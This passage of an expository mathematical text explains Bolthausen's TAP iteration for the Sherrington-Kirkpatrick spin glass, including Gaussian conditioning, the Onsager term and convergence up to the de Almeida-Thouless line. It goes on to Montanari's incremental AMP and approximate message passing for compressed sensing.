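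The linear test confirms the rule. Near $m=0$ the scheme becomes $m^{(k+1)}=\beta gm^{(k)}-\beta^2m^{(k-1)}$. Along an eigenvector of $g$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, its solutions are combinations of powers $r^k$ with $r^2-\beta\lambda r+\beta^2=0$. For $-2<\lambda<2$ the two roots are complex conjugates with product $\beta^2$, so both have modulus $\beta$. Every component therefore shrinks by a factor of about $\beta$ per step for all $\beta<1$, the whole range above the critical temperature.

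### Conditioning a random matrix on known products

With nonzero magnetisations the map is no longer linear, and we need the distribution of $gm^{(k)}$ when $m^{(k)}$ depends on $g$. The idea is easiest to see for a nonsymmetric matrix. Let $A$ be an $n\times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance $1/n$. Suppose we know the product $Y=AX$, where $X$ is a fixed $n\times t$ matrix with linearly independent columns. This gives $tn$ linear equations for the $n^2$ unknown entries of $A$, so most of the randomness in $A$ remains when $t$ is much smaller than $n$. We want the distribution of $A$ given these equations.

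Let $P=X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of $X$, and let $P^\perp=I-P$ be the projection onto the directions orthogonal to them. Then $A=AP+AP^\perp$. We know the first part completely, because

$$AP=AX(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top=Y(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

For the second part, compare an entry of $AP$ with an entry of $AP^\perp$. If they lie in different rows, they depend on different rows of $A$ and have covariance 0. If they lie in the same row, in columns $j$ and $l$, their covariance is

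$$\frac1n\sum_{a}P_{aj}P^\perp_{al}=\frac1n\,(PP^\perp)_{jl}=0,$$

since $PP^\perp=P-P^2=0$. All these entries are linear combinations of the same independent Gaussian numbers, so they are jointly Gaussian. For jointly Gaussian numbers, zero covariance implies independence, because the joint density then splits into a product. So $AP^\perp$ is independent of $AP$. The equations $AX=Y$ involve only $AP$, since $AX=APX$, and conditioning on them leaves the distribution of $AP^\perp$ as it was. This gives the conditioning formula:

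$$A\;\Big|\;\{AX=Y\}\;\overset{d}{=}\;Y(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top+\tilde A\,P^\perp,$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means equality in distribution and $\tilde A$ is a new matrix with the same distribution as $A$, independent of everything known so far.

In an iteration the columns of $X$ are not fixed in advance. The second vector may be a function of $Ax_1$, the third a function of $Ax_1$ and $Ax_2$, and so on. The formula survives this, by induction. Assume it holds after $t$ products, and let the next vector $x$ be a function of what we already know. Given that knowledge, $x$ is a fixed vector. Split it as $x=Xc+r$, with $r=P^\perp x$ orthogonal to all earlier vectors. Then

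$$Ax=Yc+\tilde Ar .$$

The first term is a combination of old products, and the second is new noise whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance $\|r\|^2/n$. Learning $Ax$ amounts to learning $\tilde Ar$, so we can apply the formula for fixed vectors again, to the matrix $\tilde A$ and the single vector $r$. That replaces $\tilde A$ by a known part plus another independent copy, which acts only on the directions orthogonal to both $r$ and the columns of $X$. This gives the conditioning formula with $x$ added to $X$ as a new column.

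So if an algorithm multiplies only by $A$, each product is a combination of earlier products and fresh noise, and no Onsager term arises. An algorithm that multiplies by both a matrix and its transpose needs a two-sided version of the conditioning formula, which Bayati and Montanari worked out for their proof. Bolthausen's matrix is symmetric, and that case already shows where the Onsager term comes from.

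### Why symmetry brings back the Onsager term

It helps to have a short notation for the average product of the coordinates of two vectors:

$$(x,y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_iy_i .$$

As with spin configurations, this is the overlap of $x$ and $y$. Take a fixed vector $\varphi$ with $(\varphi,\varphi)=1$ and let $\xi=g\varphi$. The coordinates of $\xi$ are close to independent standard Gaussians. Since $g$ is symmetric, $\xi$ also fixes $\varphi^\top g$, the products from the other side. The part of $g$ that $\xi$ determines therefore has a mirror image:

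$$g=\frac1n\big(\xi\varphi^\top+\varphi\,\xi^\top\big)-\frac1n(\xi,\varphi)\,\varphi\varphi^\top+g'.$$

The remainder $g'$ satisfies $g'\varphi=0$, and it is independent of $\xi$ by the same covariance argument. This is exact for a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose diagonal entries have variance $2/n$. Bolthausen's matrix has zeros on the diagonal, which adds terms, and a long part of his paper shows that they vanish in the limit.

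Multiply the decomposition by a vector $x$. The overlap $(\xi,\varphi)$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so we can drop its term, and

$$gx\approx(\varphi,x)\,\xi+(\xi,x)\,\varphi+g'x .$$

The first term is old noise and the last is new noise, as in the non-symmetric case. The middle term points along the old vector $\varphi$, and exists only because of the symmetry. If $x$ has nothing to do with $g$, then $(\xi,x)$ is close to zero and the term disappears. If $x$ is a function of $\xi$, it does not. For $x=\tanh(h+\beta c\,\xi)$, the law of large numbers and the Gaussian identity $\mathbb E[Zf(Z)]=\mathbb E[f'(Z)]$ give

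$$(\xi,x)\approx\mathbb E\big[Z\tanh(h+\beta cZ)\big]=\beta c\,\Big(1-\mathbb E\tanh^2(h+\beta cZ)\Big).$$

The first steps of Bolthausen's scheme have this form. The starting vector is $m^{(1)}=\sqrt q\,\mathbf 1$, so $\varphi^{(1)}=\mathbf 1$ and $\xi^{(1)}=g\mathbf 1$, the vector of row sums of $g$. The next iterate is $m^{(2)}=\tanh(h+\beta\sqrt q\,\xi^{(1)})$. The scheme starts from $\sqrt q$ because the average square of $m^{(2)}$ is then close to $\mathbb E\tanh^2(h+\beta\sqrt q\,Z)$, which equals $q$ by the definition of $q$.

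Now multiply $m^{(2)}$ by $g$. With $c=\sqrt q$ the overlap $(\xi^{(1)},m^{(2)})$ is $\beta\sqrt q\,(1-q)$, and the middle term becomes $\beta(1-q)\sqrt q\,\mathbf 1=\beta(1-q)\,m^{(1)}$. The scheme multiplies $gm^{(2)}$ by $\beta$ and then subtracts $\beta^2(1-q)\,m^{(1)}$, so the two cancel. Write $a=\mathbb E\tanh(h+\beta\sqrt q\,Z)$ for the average coordinate of $m^{(2)}$. The part of $m^{(2)}$ orthogonal to $\mathbf 1$ has average square $q-a^2$, and what is left after the cancellation is

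$$m^{(3)}\approx\tanh\Big(h+\beta\big(a\,\xi^{(1)}+\sqrt{q-a^2}\;\xi^{(2)}\big)\Big),$$

where $\xi^{(2)}$ is a fresh vector of nearly independent standard Gaussians. The bracket again has variance $a^2+(q-a^2)=q$, so the average square of $m^{(3)}$ is again close to $q$.

### The induction

Bolthausen's proof repeats this step for every $k$, starting from $g^{(1)}=g$. At step $k$, we subtract from $m^{(k)}$ its projection onto all earlier iterates and scale the remainder to average square 1 to get $\varphi^{(k)}$. We then compute the noise vector $\xi^{(k)}=g^{(k)}\varphi^{(k)}$, remove from $g^{(k)}$ everything that $\xi^{(k)}$ determines, and call the result $g^{(k+1)}$. This matrix maps $\varphi^{(1)},\dots,\varphi^{(k)}$ to zero. Given $\xi^{(1)},\dots,\xi^{(k-1)}$, it is Gaussian and independent of $\xi^{(k)}$.

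The iterates then have a simple description in terms of a few fixed numbers. There are coefficients $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$, with $\gamma_1=a$, such that

$$m^{(k)}\approx\sum_{t<k}\gamma_t\,\varphi^{(t)}+\sqrt{q-s_{k-1}}\;\varphi^{(k)},\qquad s_k=\sum_{t\le k}\gamma_t^2,$$

$$m^{(k+1)}\approx\tanh\Big(h+\beta\Big(\sum_{t<k}\gamma_t\,\xi^{(t)}+\sqrt{q-s_{k-1}}\;\xi^{(k)}\Big)\Big).$$

The coefficients in the two lines are the same. Once the Onsager term has removed the feedback from earlier iterates, multiplication by $g$ only replaces each direction $\varphi^{(t)}$ with the noise vector $\xi^{(t)}$.

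The Onsager term cancels for general $k$ as it did for $k=2$. The decomposition of $g$ leaves a term $(\xi^{(t)},m^{(k)})\,\varphi^{(t)}$ for every earlier $t$. By the Gaussian identity, each overlap $(\xi^{(t)},m^{(k)})$ is $\beta(1-q)$ times the coefficient of $\xi^{(t)}$ in $m^{(k)}$. These coefficients are also the coefficients of $m^{(k-1)}$ along the $\varphi^{(t)}$, so the terms add up to $\beta(1-q)\,m^{(k-1)}$, which is the Onsager term.

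Since the coefficients agree, the Gaussian fields inside two later iterates $m^{(j+1)}$ and $m^{(k+1)}$ have covariance equal to the overlap of $m^{(j)}$ and $m^{(k)}$. This reduces the whole $n$-dimensional iteration to a recursion for one number. Define

$$\psi(t)=\mathbb E\big[\tanh(h+\beta G)\tanh(h+\beta G')\big],$$

where $G$ and $G'$ are Gaussians with mean 0, variance $q$ and covariance $t$. Then $(m^{(j+1)},m^{(k+1)})\approx\psi\big((m^{(j)},m^{(k)})\big)$. The overlap of the starting vector with any later iterate is $\rho_1=a\sqrt q$. It follows that for all $j<k$

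$$(m^{(j)},m^{(k)})\approx\rho_j,\qquad\rho_{j+1}=\psi(\rho_j).$$

The limit of the overlap depends only on the earlier of the two iterates. For a fixed number of steps, the probability that an overlap differs from its limit by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $C\exp(-\varepsilon^2n/C)$, with a constant $C$ that may grow with the number of steps. None of this requires high temperature, which matters only for the behaviour of the numbers $\rho_j$.

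### Convergence up to the de Almeida-Thouless line

All iterates after the first have average square close to $q$, so the average squared difference between $m^{(k)}$ and any later iterate tends to $2(q-\rho_k)$. The iteration converges if and only if $\rho_k$ tends to $q$.

Bolthausen shows that $\psi$ is increasing and convex on the interval from 0 to $q$, with $\psi(0)=a^2>0$ and $\psi(q)=q$. Its slope at the right end is

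$$\kappa=\psi'(q)=\beta^2\,\mathbb E\cosh^{-4}\big(h+\beta\sqrt q\,Z\big).$$

If $\kappa\le1$, convexity keeps the curve above the diagonal until it reaches $q$, so each $\rho_{k+1}=\psi(\rho_k)$ is larger than $\rho_k$ and the sequence climbs to $q$. If $\kappa>1$, the curve crosses the diagonal once before $q$, and the sequence stops at that crossing. The condition $\kappa\le1$ is the one that de Almeida and Thouless found in 1978, when they studied the stability of Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's solution, and $\kappa=1$ is the de Almeida-Thouless (AT) line. Bolthausen's theorem, for $h>0$, reads: if $\kappa\le1$, then

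$$\lim_{k,k'\to\infty}\;\limsup_{n\to\infty}\;\mathbb E\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(m_i^{(k)}-m_i^{(k')}\big)^2=0,$$

and if $\kappa<1$, the average squared difference between successive iterates is at most $C\lambda^k$ for some $\lambda<1$. On the line itself the convergence is slower. There the slope at $q$ is exactly 1, the curvature of $\psi$ alone drives $\rho_k$ towards $q$, and the distance shrinks only like a constant over $k$.

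For $\beta=0.5$ and $h=0.3$, solving $q=\mathbb E\tanh^2(0.3+0.5\sqrt q\,Z)$ gives $q\approx0.1017$, so the field inside the $\tanh$ has mean 0.3 and standard deviation about 0.16. The Onsager coefficient $\beta^2(1-q)$ is about 0.225. The slope $\kappa$ is $\beta^2$ times the average of $\cosh^{-4}=(1-\tanh^2)^2$. That average is $1-2q+\mathbb E\tanh^4\approx1-0.2034+0.0170=0.8136$, so $\kappa\approx0.203$. The starting overlap uses $a\approx0.285$.

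| $k$ | Overlap $\rho_k$ of $m^{(k)}$ with every later iterate | Average squared difference $2(q-\rho_k)$ | Share of new noise in the field of $m^{(k+1)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0908 | 0.0218 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.0995 | 0.0044 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.1013 | 0.0009 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.1016 | 0.0002 | 0.8% |

Each step reduces the squared difference about fivefold, as expected from the slope. The last column is $(q-s_{k-1})/q$. Each iteration adds less fresh noise than the one before, so the iterates converge.

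The AT line starts at $\beta=1$, $h=0$, and a stronger field allows a larger $\beta$. For strong fields and low temperatures, Gayrard gives the condition as $\frac{4}{3\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\beta\,e^{-(h/\beta)^2/2}<1$, which at $\beta=10$ requires $h$ above about 18.

The theorem takes the limit $n\to\infty$ before the limit of many steps. For a given matrix, it therefore describes a fixed number of iterations in a very large system and does not guarantee an exact solution after infinitely many. Gufler and colleagues point out that discussing the true solutions would need the opposite order. They also object that Bolthausen's scheme contains $q$ from the start, although the iteration should produce the size of the magnetisations. Their own version uses the average square of the current iterate and can start from any vector that does not depend on the couplings. It converges if and only if $\kappa\le1$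 (with no field and $\beta>1$, the starting vector must also be bounded away from zero).

### From the iterates to the true magnetisations

The theorem produces approximate solutions of the TAP equations, but a solution need not be the vector of magnetisations. Bolthausen states that his paper has no results about the SK model. In *On convergence of the cavity and Bolthausen's TAP iterations*, Chen and Tang (2021) connected his iteration to the magnetisations through a different iteration that never uses the same coupling twice.

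Their iteration follows the cavity equation, in which the field on spin $i$ comes from a system that lacks spin $i$. To compute the values in that smaller system, they remove a further spin, and so on. After three steps, the value at spin $i$ depends on the couplings along paths $i\to j\to r\to l$ through four different spins. No path returns to a spin it has visited, so the scheme has no Onsager term. They show that after $k$ steps the mean squared difference between its result and that of the corresponding scheme with an Onsager term, such as Bolthausen's, is at most $C_k/n$. The Onsager term therefore has the same effect, up to a vanishing error, as removing every path that revisits a spin. The comparison also gives a second proof, without conditioning, that the iterates behave like Gaussians.

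The true magnetisations also satisfy the cavity equation when the temperature is high enough. Unrolling that equation $k$ times gives the same paths as Chen and Tang's iteration, but the paths end at the true magnetisations of a system with a few spins removed instead of at the iteration's starting values. The two fields at spin $i$ are then jointly Gaussian with variance $q$, and their covariance is the overlap between the magnetisations and the iterate. That overlap therefore also obeys the recursion $\psi$ and increases from the same starting value $a\sqrt q$ to $q$, so the distance between the iterates and the magnetisations goes to zero.

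The cavity equation needs the overlap of two configurations drawn from the Gibbs measure to be close to $q$. Chen and Tang assume that the expected squared deviation from $q$ tends to 0 as $n\to\infty$, uniformly over a small interval of inverse temperatures ending at $\beta$. Under this condition they prove that

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb E\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\langle\sigma_i\rangle-m_i^{(k)}\big)^2=0 .$$

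By 2021 mathematicians had proved that the overlap concentrates in large parts, but not all, of the region $\kappa\le1$. Bolthausen had noted in his paper that nobody had proved that the AT line is the boundary of the high-temperature phase. Toninelli had already proved one half of this, that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's formula for the free energy fails when $\kappa>1$. Lopatto (2026) proved the other half in *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, where he showed that the formula is correct whenever $\kappa\le1$ and $h>0$ by checking that a single overlap value $q$ minimises Parisi's general expression for the free energy.

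Kusuoka and Nakajima (2026), in *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, then proved the concentration itself, settling the problem that Adhikari and colleagues had left open. For $h>0$ and $\kappa<1$, the expected squared deviation of the overlap from $q$ is at most $C/n$, with the same constant $C$ for all parameters in a given closed and bounded set strictly inside the line. They reward pairs of configurations whose overlap differs from $q$ and show that a small reward does not change the limiting free energy. It follows that large deviations are exponentially unlikely, and a cavity argument, which adds one spin at a time, sharpens this to the rate $1/n$. They also checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

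A uniform bound on closed sets is stronger than Chen and Tang's condition, so the two results together imply that Bolthausen's iteration converges to the magnetisations of the SK model strictly inside the AT line with a positive field. Each step takes about $n^2$ operations, whereas the definition of the magnetisations involves $2^n$ terms. The bound does not extend to the line itself, because the variance of the rescaled overlap $\sqrt n\,(R-q)$, where $R$ is the overlap of two configurations, diverges there.

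Bolthausen later used the iterates to derive the high-temperature formula for the free energy at small $\beta$. Gayrard proved that the TAP free energy per spin, evaluated at $m^{(k)}$, tends to Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's formula whenever $\kappa\le1$. In a smaller region that includes all $\beta<1/2$, this limit is also the limiting maximum of a slightly modified TAP free energy.

### Low temperature: adding the noise in small steps

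Beyond the AT line, $\rho_k$ converges to a value $\tilde q<q$. The share of new noise in each step therefore does not go to zero, and the iterates do not converge, although they have the right size. Gufler and colleagues describe the field on a spin after many steps as the sum of two independent Gaussian parts. One has variance $\beta^2\tilde q$ and is common to all iterates, and the other has variance $\beta^2(q-\tilde q)$ and is new at every step. With no external field and $\beta>1$, the common part vanishes because $a=0$, so the whole field is new at every step.

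Montanari (2019), in *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*, found an iteration that does reach approximate solutions at low temperature, for $h=0$. It adds the noise in many small portions and keeps every portion it has added. The method, incremental approximate message passing (AMP), builds a vector $z$ as a sum of increments $\sqrt\delta\,f_k$, where $\delta$ is a small step size. Each $f_k$ is the newest Gaussian vector $u^k$, multiplied coordinate by coordinate with an amplitude that depends only on earlier steps. (Montanari also cuts off very large values of $u^k$ for technical reasons.) Because the amplitude does not involve $u^k$, successive increments are orthogonal in the limit, and the Gaussian vectors $u^1,u^2,\dots$ behave as if they were independent. The next one comes from

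$$u^{k+1}=g f_k-b_k f_{k-1},$$

where $b_k$ is the average amplitude. This is the same kind of Onsager term as Bolthausen's, with the vector from one step earlier. A general iteration of this type would need a term for every earlier step, but here the others vanish in the limit.

The amplitudes come from Parisi's theory of the low-temperature phase. Its central object is the Parisi measure, a probability distribution on $[0,1]$ that describes the overlaps between configurations. Let $\mu(t)$ be the probability it gives to overlaps of at most $t$, and let $q_*$ be the largest overlap in its support. A function $\Phi(t,x)$ solves the partial differential equation

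$$\partial_t\Phi+\tfrac{\beta^2}2\big(\partial_{xx}\Phi+\mu(t)(\partial_x\Phi)^2\big)=0,\qquad\Phi(1,x)=\log(2\cosh x).$$

As $\delta\to0$, each coordinate of $z$ follows a random path $Z_t$, driven by a Brownian motion $B_t$ together with an auxiliary field $X_t$. Both start at 0, and at time $t$ they have reached

$$X_t=\beta B_t+\beta^2\int_0^t\mu(s)\,\partial_x\Phi(s,X_s)\,ds,\qquad Z_t=\beta\int_0^t\partial_{xx}\Phi(s,X_s)\,dB_s .$$

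Montanari shows that $Z_t=\partial_x\Phi(t,X_t)$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, as a magnetisation must. He also uses the identity $\mathbb E Z_t^2=t$, so $t$ measures the size of the vector. The algorithm stops at $t=q_*$.

One can check that the final vector solves the TAP equations. Summing the rule for $u^{k+1}$ over all steps gives

$$gz\approx B_{q_*}+\int_0^{q_*}b(t)\,dZ_t,\qquad b(t)=\beta\int_t^1\mu(s)\,ds,$$

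where the formula for $b(t)$ is Montanari's value for the average amplitude. Since $\mu(s)=1$ for $s\ge q_*$, we have $b(q_*)=\beta(1-q_*)$. Integrating by parts turns the integral into $\beta(1-q_*)Z_{q_*}+\beta\int_0^{q_*}\mu(t)Z_t\,dt$. Now multiply by $\beta$. The terms $\beta B_{q_*}$ and $\beta^2\int_0^{q_*}\mu(t)Z_t\,dt$ together are exactly $X_{q_*}$, by its defining equation, so

$$\beta gz\approx X_{q_*}+\beta^2(1-q_*)\,z .$$

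At $t=q_*$ the function $\Phi$ equals $\log\cosh x$ plus a constant, so $z=\tanh(X_{q_*})$, and therefore

$$z\approx\tanh\big(\beta gz-\beta^2(1-q_*)\,z\big).$$

This is the TAP equation with $q$ replaced by $q_*$, the overlap of two configurations from the same pure state, as in Auffinger and Jagannath's equation for a single state.

Montanari's main aim was to find configurations of nearly optimal energy. For large $\beta$, rounding $z$ to $\pm1$ gives a configuration whose energy is within a factor $1-\varepsilon$ of the best possible, using $C(\varepsilon)\,n^2$ operations in total. As $n\to\infty$, the optimum is about 0.763 per spin (counting satisfied couplings as positive), while taking the signs of the leading eigenvector of $g$ gives only $2/\pi\approx0.637$.

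Montanari's proof makes one assumption, full replica symmetry breaking, which means that for all large enough $\beta$ the support of the Parisi measure is the whole interval from 0 to $q_*$. The identity $\mathbb E Z_t^2=t$ holds at overlaps $t$ in the support, so under this assumption it holds throughout the algorithm's run. In 2019 physicists widely believed that full replica symmetry breaking holds for all $\beta>1$, mainly because of precise numerical solutions. *Existence of Full Replica Symmetry Breaking for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (2025) proves it just below the critical temperature. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proves it for every $\beta>1$, which removes the unproved hypothesis from Montanari's theorem.

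Lopatto's argument uses the function $V(t)=\mathbb E Z_t^2$. At every overlap in the support, $V(t)=t$ and the slope of $V$ is at most 1. If the support had a gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$, then $V$ would rise by $a_2-a_1$ across it, and its average slope there would be 1. But Lopatto shows that inside a gap the slope can only fall and then rise. Since it is at most 1 at both ends, it is below 1 in between. The average slope would then be below 1, which is a contradiction, so the support has no gap.

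Lopatto (2026), in *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field*, proved that beyond the AT line in a positive field, the support of the Parisi measure is again an interval $[q_-,q_+]$, with positive probability at each end point, but now $q_->0$. Montanari's construction starts from the zero vector and uses $V(t)=t$ from $t=0$ onwards, so it does not carry over unchanged to a system in a field.

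## Approximate message passing for compressed sensing (2009)

Compressed sensing recovers a signal $x_0$ with $N$ coordinates from only $n<N$ linear measurements $y=Ax_0$. In magnetic resonance imaging, for example, each measurement is a weighted sum of all the pixels of an image, and taking fewer measurements shortens the scan. We know $y$ and the $n\times N$ matrix $A$, whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $1/n$.

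With fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many vectors satisfy $Ax=y$, so recovering the signal requires a further assumption. The usual one is that the signal is sparse, meaning that only $k$ of its $N$ coordinates are nonzero, though we do not know which. Two ratios describe how hard a problem is. The undersampling ratio $\delta=n/N$ is the number of measurements per unknown, and the sparsity ratio $\rho=k/n$ is the number of nonzeros per measurement. With 1,000 unknowns, 500 measurements and 100 nonzeros, $\delta=0.5$ and $\rho=0.2$. Someone who knew the positions of the nonzeros could solve for their values whenever $\rho\le1$, and no method can do better than that.

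### An expensive method and a cheap one

Finding the sparsest solution by search means trying sets of positions for the nonzero entries, and the number of sets grows exponentially with $N$. The standard substitute is the solution of $Ax=y$ with the smallest sum of absolute values, $\|x\|_1=\sum_i|x_i|$. This choice favours zeros. For example, among all pairs with $x_1+2x_2=2$, the pair $(0,1)$ has the smallest sum of absolute values, while the pair with the smallest sum of squares is $(0.4,\,0.8)$, which has no zeros.

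Minimising $\|x\|_1$ under linear constraints is a linear program, for which good general solvers exist. In the limit of large problems, each $\delta$ has a critical $\rho$ below which the probability of exact recovery tends to 1 and above which it tends to 0. Donoho and Tanner had located this boundary by counting the faces of randomly projected polytopes. The drawback is computing time. An image of a million pixels gives a linear program with millions of variables and tens of thousands of constraints, and in 2009 solvers took minutes or hours on the largest problems of interest.

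The cheap alternative is iterative soft thresholding. The soft threshold function pulls a number towards zero by a fixed amount $\theta$ and stops at zero:

$$\eta(u;\theta)=\begin{cases}u-\theta & u>\theta\\ 0 & -\theta\le u\le\theta\\ u+\theta & u<-\theta.\end{cases}$$

Starting from $x^0=0$, the iteration alternates between an estimate $x^t$ and a residual $z^t$, the part of the measurements that the estimate does not explain:

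$$x^{t+1}=\eta\big(x^t+A^\top z^t;\theta_t\big),\qquad z^t=y-Ax^t.$$

The vector $A^\top y$ equals the signal $x_0$ plus noise that looks Gaussian. Most coordinates of the signal are zero, so setting the small coordinates of $A^\top y$ to zero removes more noise than signal. The resulting estimate is closer to $x_0$, so the remaining noise should be smaller, and one can repeat the step with a lower threshold. Each round takes two matrix-vector multiplications.

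Thresholding algorithms take less computation than linear programming, but when Maleki and Donoho tuned a wide range of them as well as they could, every one failed at values of $\rho$ where linear programming still succeeded.

### The AMP iteration

Donoho and colleagues changed one line. Approximate message passing (AMP) keeps the rule for $x^{t+1}$ and adds a multiple of the previous residual to the new one:

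$$x^{t+1}=\eta\big(x^t+A^\top z^t;\theta_t\big),\qquad z^t=y-Ax^t+b_t\,z^{t-1},\qquad b_t=\frac1\delta\Big\langle\eta'\big(x^{t-1}+A^\top z^{t-1};\theta_{t-1}\big)\Big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets denote the average over the $N$ coordinates, and $\eta'$ is the derivative of $\eta$ with respect to its first argument. The iteration starts with $z^0=y$. The derivative of the soft threshold is 1 where the output is nonzero and 0 where it is zero, so $b_t$ is the number of nonzero coordinates of $x^t$ divided by the number of measurements, and finding it takes almost no computation. The added term is the Onsager term that Thouless, Anderson and Palmer had found in spin glasses, and as in Bolthausen's scheme, it involves a vector from one step earlier.

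### From $nN$ messages to two vectors

Donoho and colleagues obtained the term from a larger algorithm, message passing on a graph. The graph has one node for each unknown $i$ and one for each measurement $a$. Every measurement involves every unknown, so an edge joins each pair $(i,a)$, which makes it a complete bipartite graph. In each round, two numbers travel along every edge:

$$x_{i\to a}^{t+1}=\eta\Big(\sum_{b\ne a}A_{bi}\,z_{b\to i}^t;\theta_t\Big),\qquad z_{a\to i}^t=y_a-\sum_{j\neq i}A_{aj}\,x_{j\to a}^t .$$

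The message $x_{i\to a}$ is an estimate of unknown $i$ made without measurement $a$, and the message $z_{a\to i}$ is the residual of measurement $a$ without the contribution of unknown $i$. Leaving out the receiving node stops it from getting its own information back, just as removing spin $i$ does in the cavity method.

The price is $nN$ messages of each kind, or 500,000 for 1,000 unknowns and 500 measurements. But the messages that leave one node are nearly equal, because each omits only one term out of hundreds. We can therefore write

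$$x^t_{i\to a}=x^t_i+\Delta x^t_{i\to a},\qquad z^t_{a\to i}=z^t_a+\Delta z^t_{a\to i},$$

where the corrections $\Delta$ are of order $1/\sqrt N$, and keep track of what they add up to.

Take the residuals first. In $z_{a\to i}^t$ the only term that depends on $i$ is the omitted one, so $\Delta z^t_{a\to i}=A_{ai}x_i^t$. Inserting this into the rule for $x$ gives a sum over measurements,

$$\sum_b A_{bi}\,\Delta z^t_{b\to i}=x_i^t\sum_b A_{bi}^2\approx x_i^t ,$$

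since $n$ squares of average size $1/n$ add up to 1. This is where the $x^t$ inside the threshold function comes from. The estimate, too, omits one term, $A_{ai}z_a^t$. To first order, this omission changes the output of $\eta$ by its size times the derivative:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\eta\big(x_i^t+(A^\top z^t)_i;\theta_t\big),\qquad \Delta x^{t+1}_{i\to a}=-A_{ai}\,z_a^t\;\eta'\big(x_i^t+(A^\top z^t)_i;\theta_t\big).$$

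Now put $\Delta x$, one step earlier, into the rule for the residual. Its contribution to $z_a^t$ is

$$-\sum_jA_{aj}\,\Delta x^t_{j\to a}=z_a^{t-1}\sum_jA_{aj}^2\;\eta'\big(x_j^{t-1}+(A^\top z^{t-1})_j;\theta_{t-1}\big)\approx b_t\,z_a^{t-1}.$$

As in the TAP equations, the squared matrix entries add up to a term of order one, the Onsager term.

In each half of the round, a sum of squares thus returns a term to its origin. Plain iterative thresholding keeps the returning $x^t$ but drops the returning $z^{t-1}$. The expansion therefore shows that the plain method includes one of the two corrections, although *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* describes it as the result of neglecting the dependence on the excluded index altogether.

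*Statistical physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* (2011) carries out the same reduction for measurements with added noise and finds that the full and reduced algorithms perform equally well.

### Where the messages come from

In a 2010 companion paper, Donoho and colleagues derived the messages from belief propagation, a general method for computing the distribution of each variable in a large probability model by passing distributions along the edges of a graph. The method is exact when the graph has no cycles and approximate otherwise.

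Their model gives a vector $s$ a probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\|s\|_1)$, restricted to the solutions of $As=y$. As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the solution of the linear program. A message from measurement $a$ to unknown $i$ is the distribution of the value of $s_i$ that would satisfy equation $a$ if the other unknowns followed their current messages. That value is a sum of many small independent terms, so its distribution is nearly Gaussian and can be described by a mean and a variance. The variances hardly differ from edge to edge. The next message is proportional to the product of these Gaussians and $\exp(-\beta|s_i|)$. For large $\beta$, its mean is the value of $s$ that minimises $|s|+(s-u)^2/(2\theta)$, where $u$ is the combined mean of the Gaussians. This value is $\eta(u;\theta)$.

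The density of the graph therefore simplifies belief propagation, although it had seemed to rule the method out. The derivation also gives a rule for the threshold, $\theta_t=b_t\,\theta_{t-1}$, so there is no parameter to tune.

One can also read off where the algorithm ends up. Suppose it settles at fixed values $x$, $z$, $\theta$ and $b$, with $b<1$. The residual rule gives $(1-b)z=y-Ax$. The rule for $x$ gives $(A^\top z)_i=\theta\,\mathrm{sign}(x_i)$ where $x_i\neq0$ and $|(A^\top z)_i|\le\theta$ elsewhere. Multiplying by $1-b$, we get the same conditions for $A^\top(y-Ax)$ with $\lambda=(1-b)\theta$ in place of $\theta$. These are the conditions for $x$ to minimise

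$$\tfrac12\|y-Ax\|^2+\lambda\|x\|_1 ,$$

a convex problem that statisticians call the lasso, and which approaches the linear program as $\lambda\to0$. Plain thresholding has fixed points of the same kind, with $\lambda=\theta$. The Onsager term therefore does not change which family of problems the iteration solves. It changes the path there, and so whether and how fast the iteration arrives.

Donoho and colleagues pointed out that their approximation concerns a single step. Errors that vanish at each step could in principle build up over several, which they thought unlikely but could not rule out. Genovese and Piana (2026), in *Derivation of the AMP equations from belief propagation*, studied this problem in an easier case, minimising the sum of squares instead of the sum of absolute values. The solution is then $A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}y$, which is not sparse. This case is easier because a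 Gaussian message times $\exp(-\beta s^2)$ is again Gaussian. With absolute values, the messages alternate between Gaussian and non-Gaussian shapes, and each step multiplies about $n$ approximate densities, so an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ in each factor is already too large.

Genovese and Piana describe their result as, to the best of their knowledge, the first fully rigorous derivation of AMP from belief propagation. However, their recursion has no term in the previous residual, because one of their lemmas bounds its contribution by order $1/\sqrt N$. The second step of their own message equations contradicts this bound. The threshold function there is multiplication by a constant $c_t$, and the contribution to coordinate $i$ is $c_1(c_0/\delta)\sum_bA_{bi}y_b$, which is of order one. This part of the proof seems to need repair, so the quadratic case does not yet give the 2009 iteration.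 *Fourier Analysis of Iterative Algorithms* (2024) treats the second half of the derivation, from numerical messages to AMP, as an equivalence between two iterations on a square matrix.

### An earlier algorithm for radio receivers

Kabashima had already run belief propagation on such a dense graph in *A statistical-mechanical approach to CDMA multiuser detection* (2003), to separate the signals of many radio users. In code-division multiple access (CDMA), all users transmit at once. Each multiplies its bit, $+1$ or $-1$, by its own random code, and the receiver gets the sum of all the products plus noise. Recovering the bits again means inferring $x_0$ from $y=Ax_0+\text{noise}$, but the algorithm uses $\tanh$ instead of the soft threshold because the unknowns are $\pm1$.

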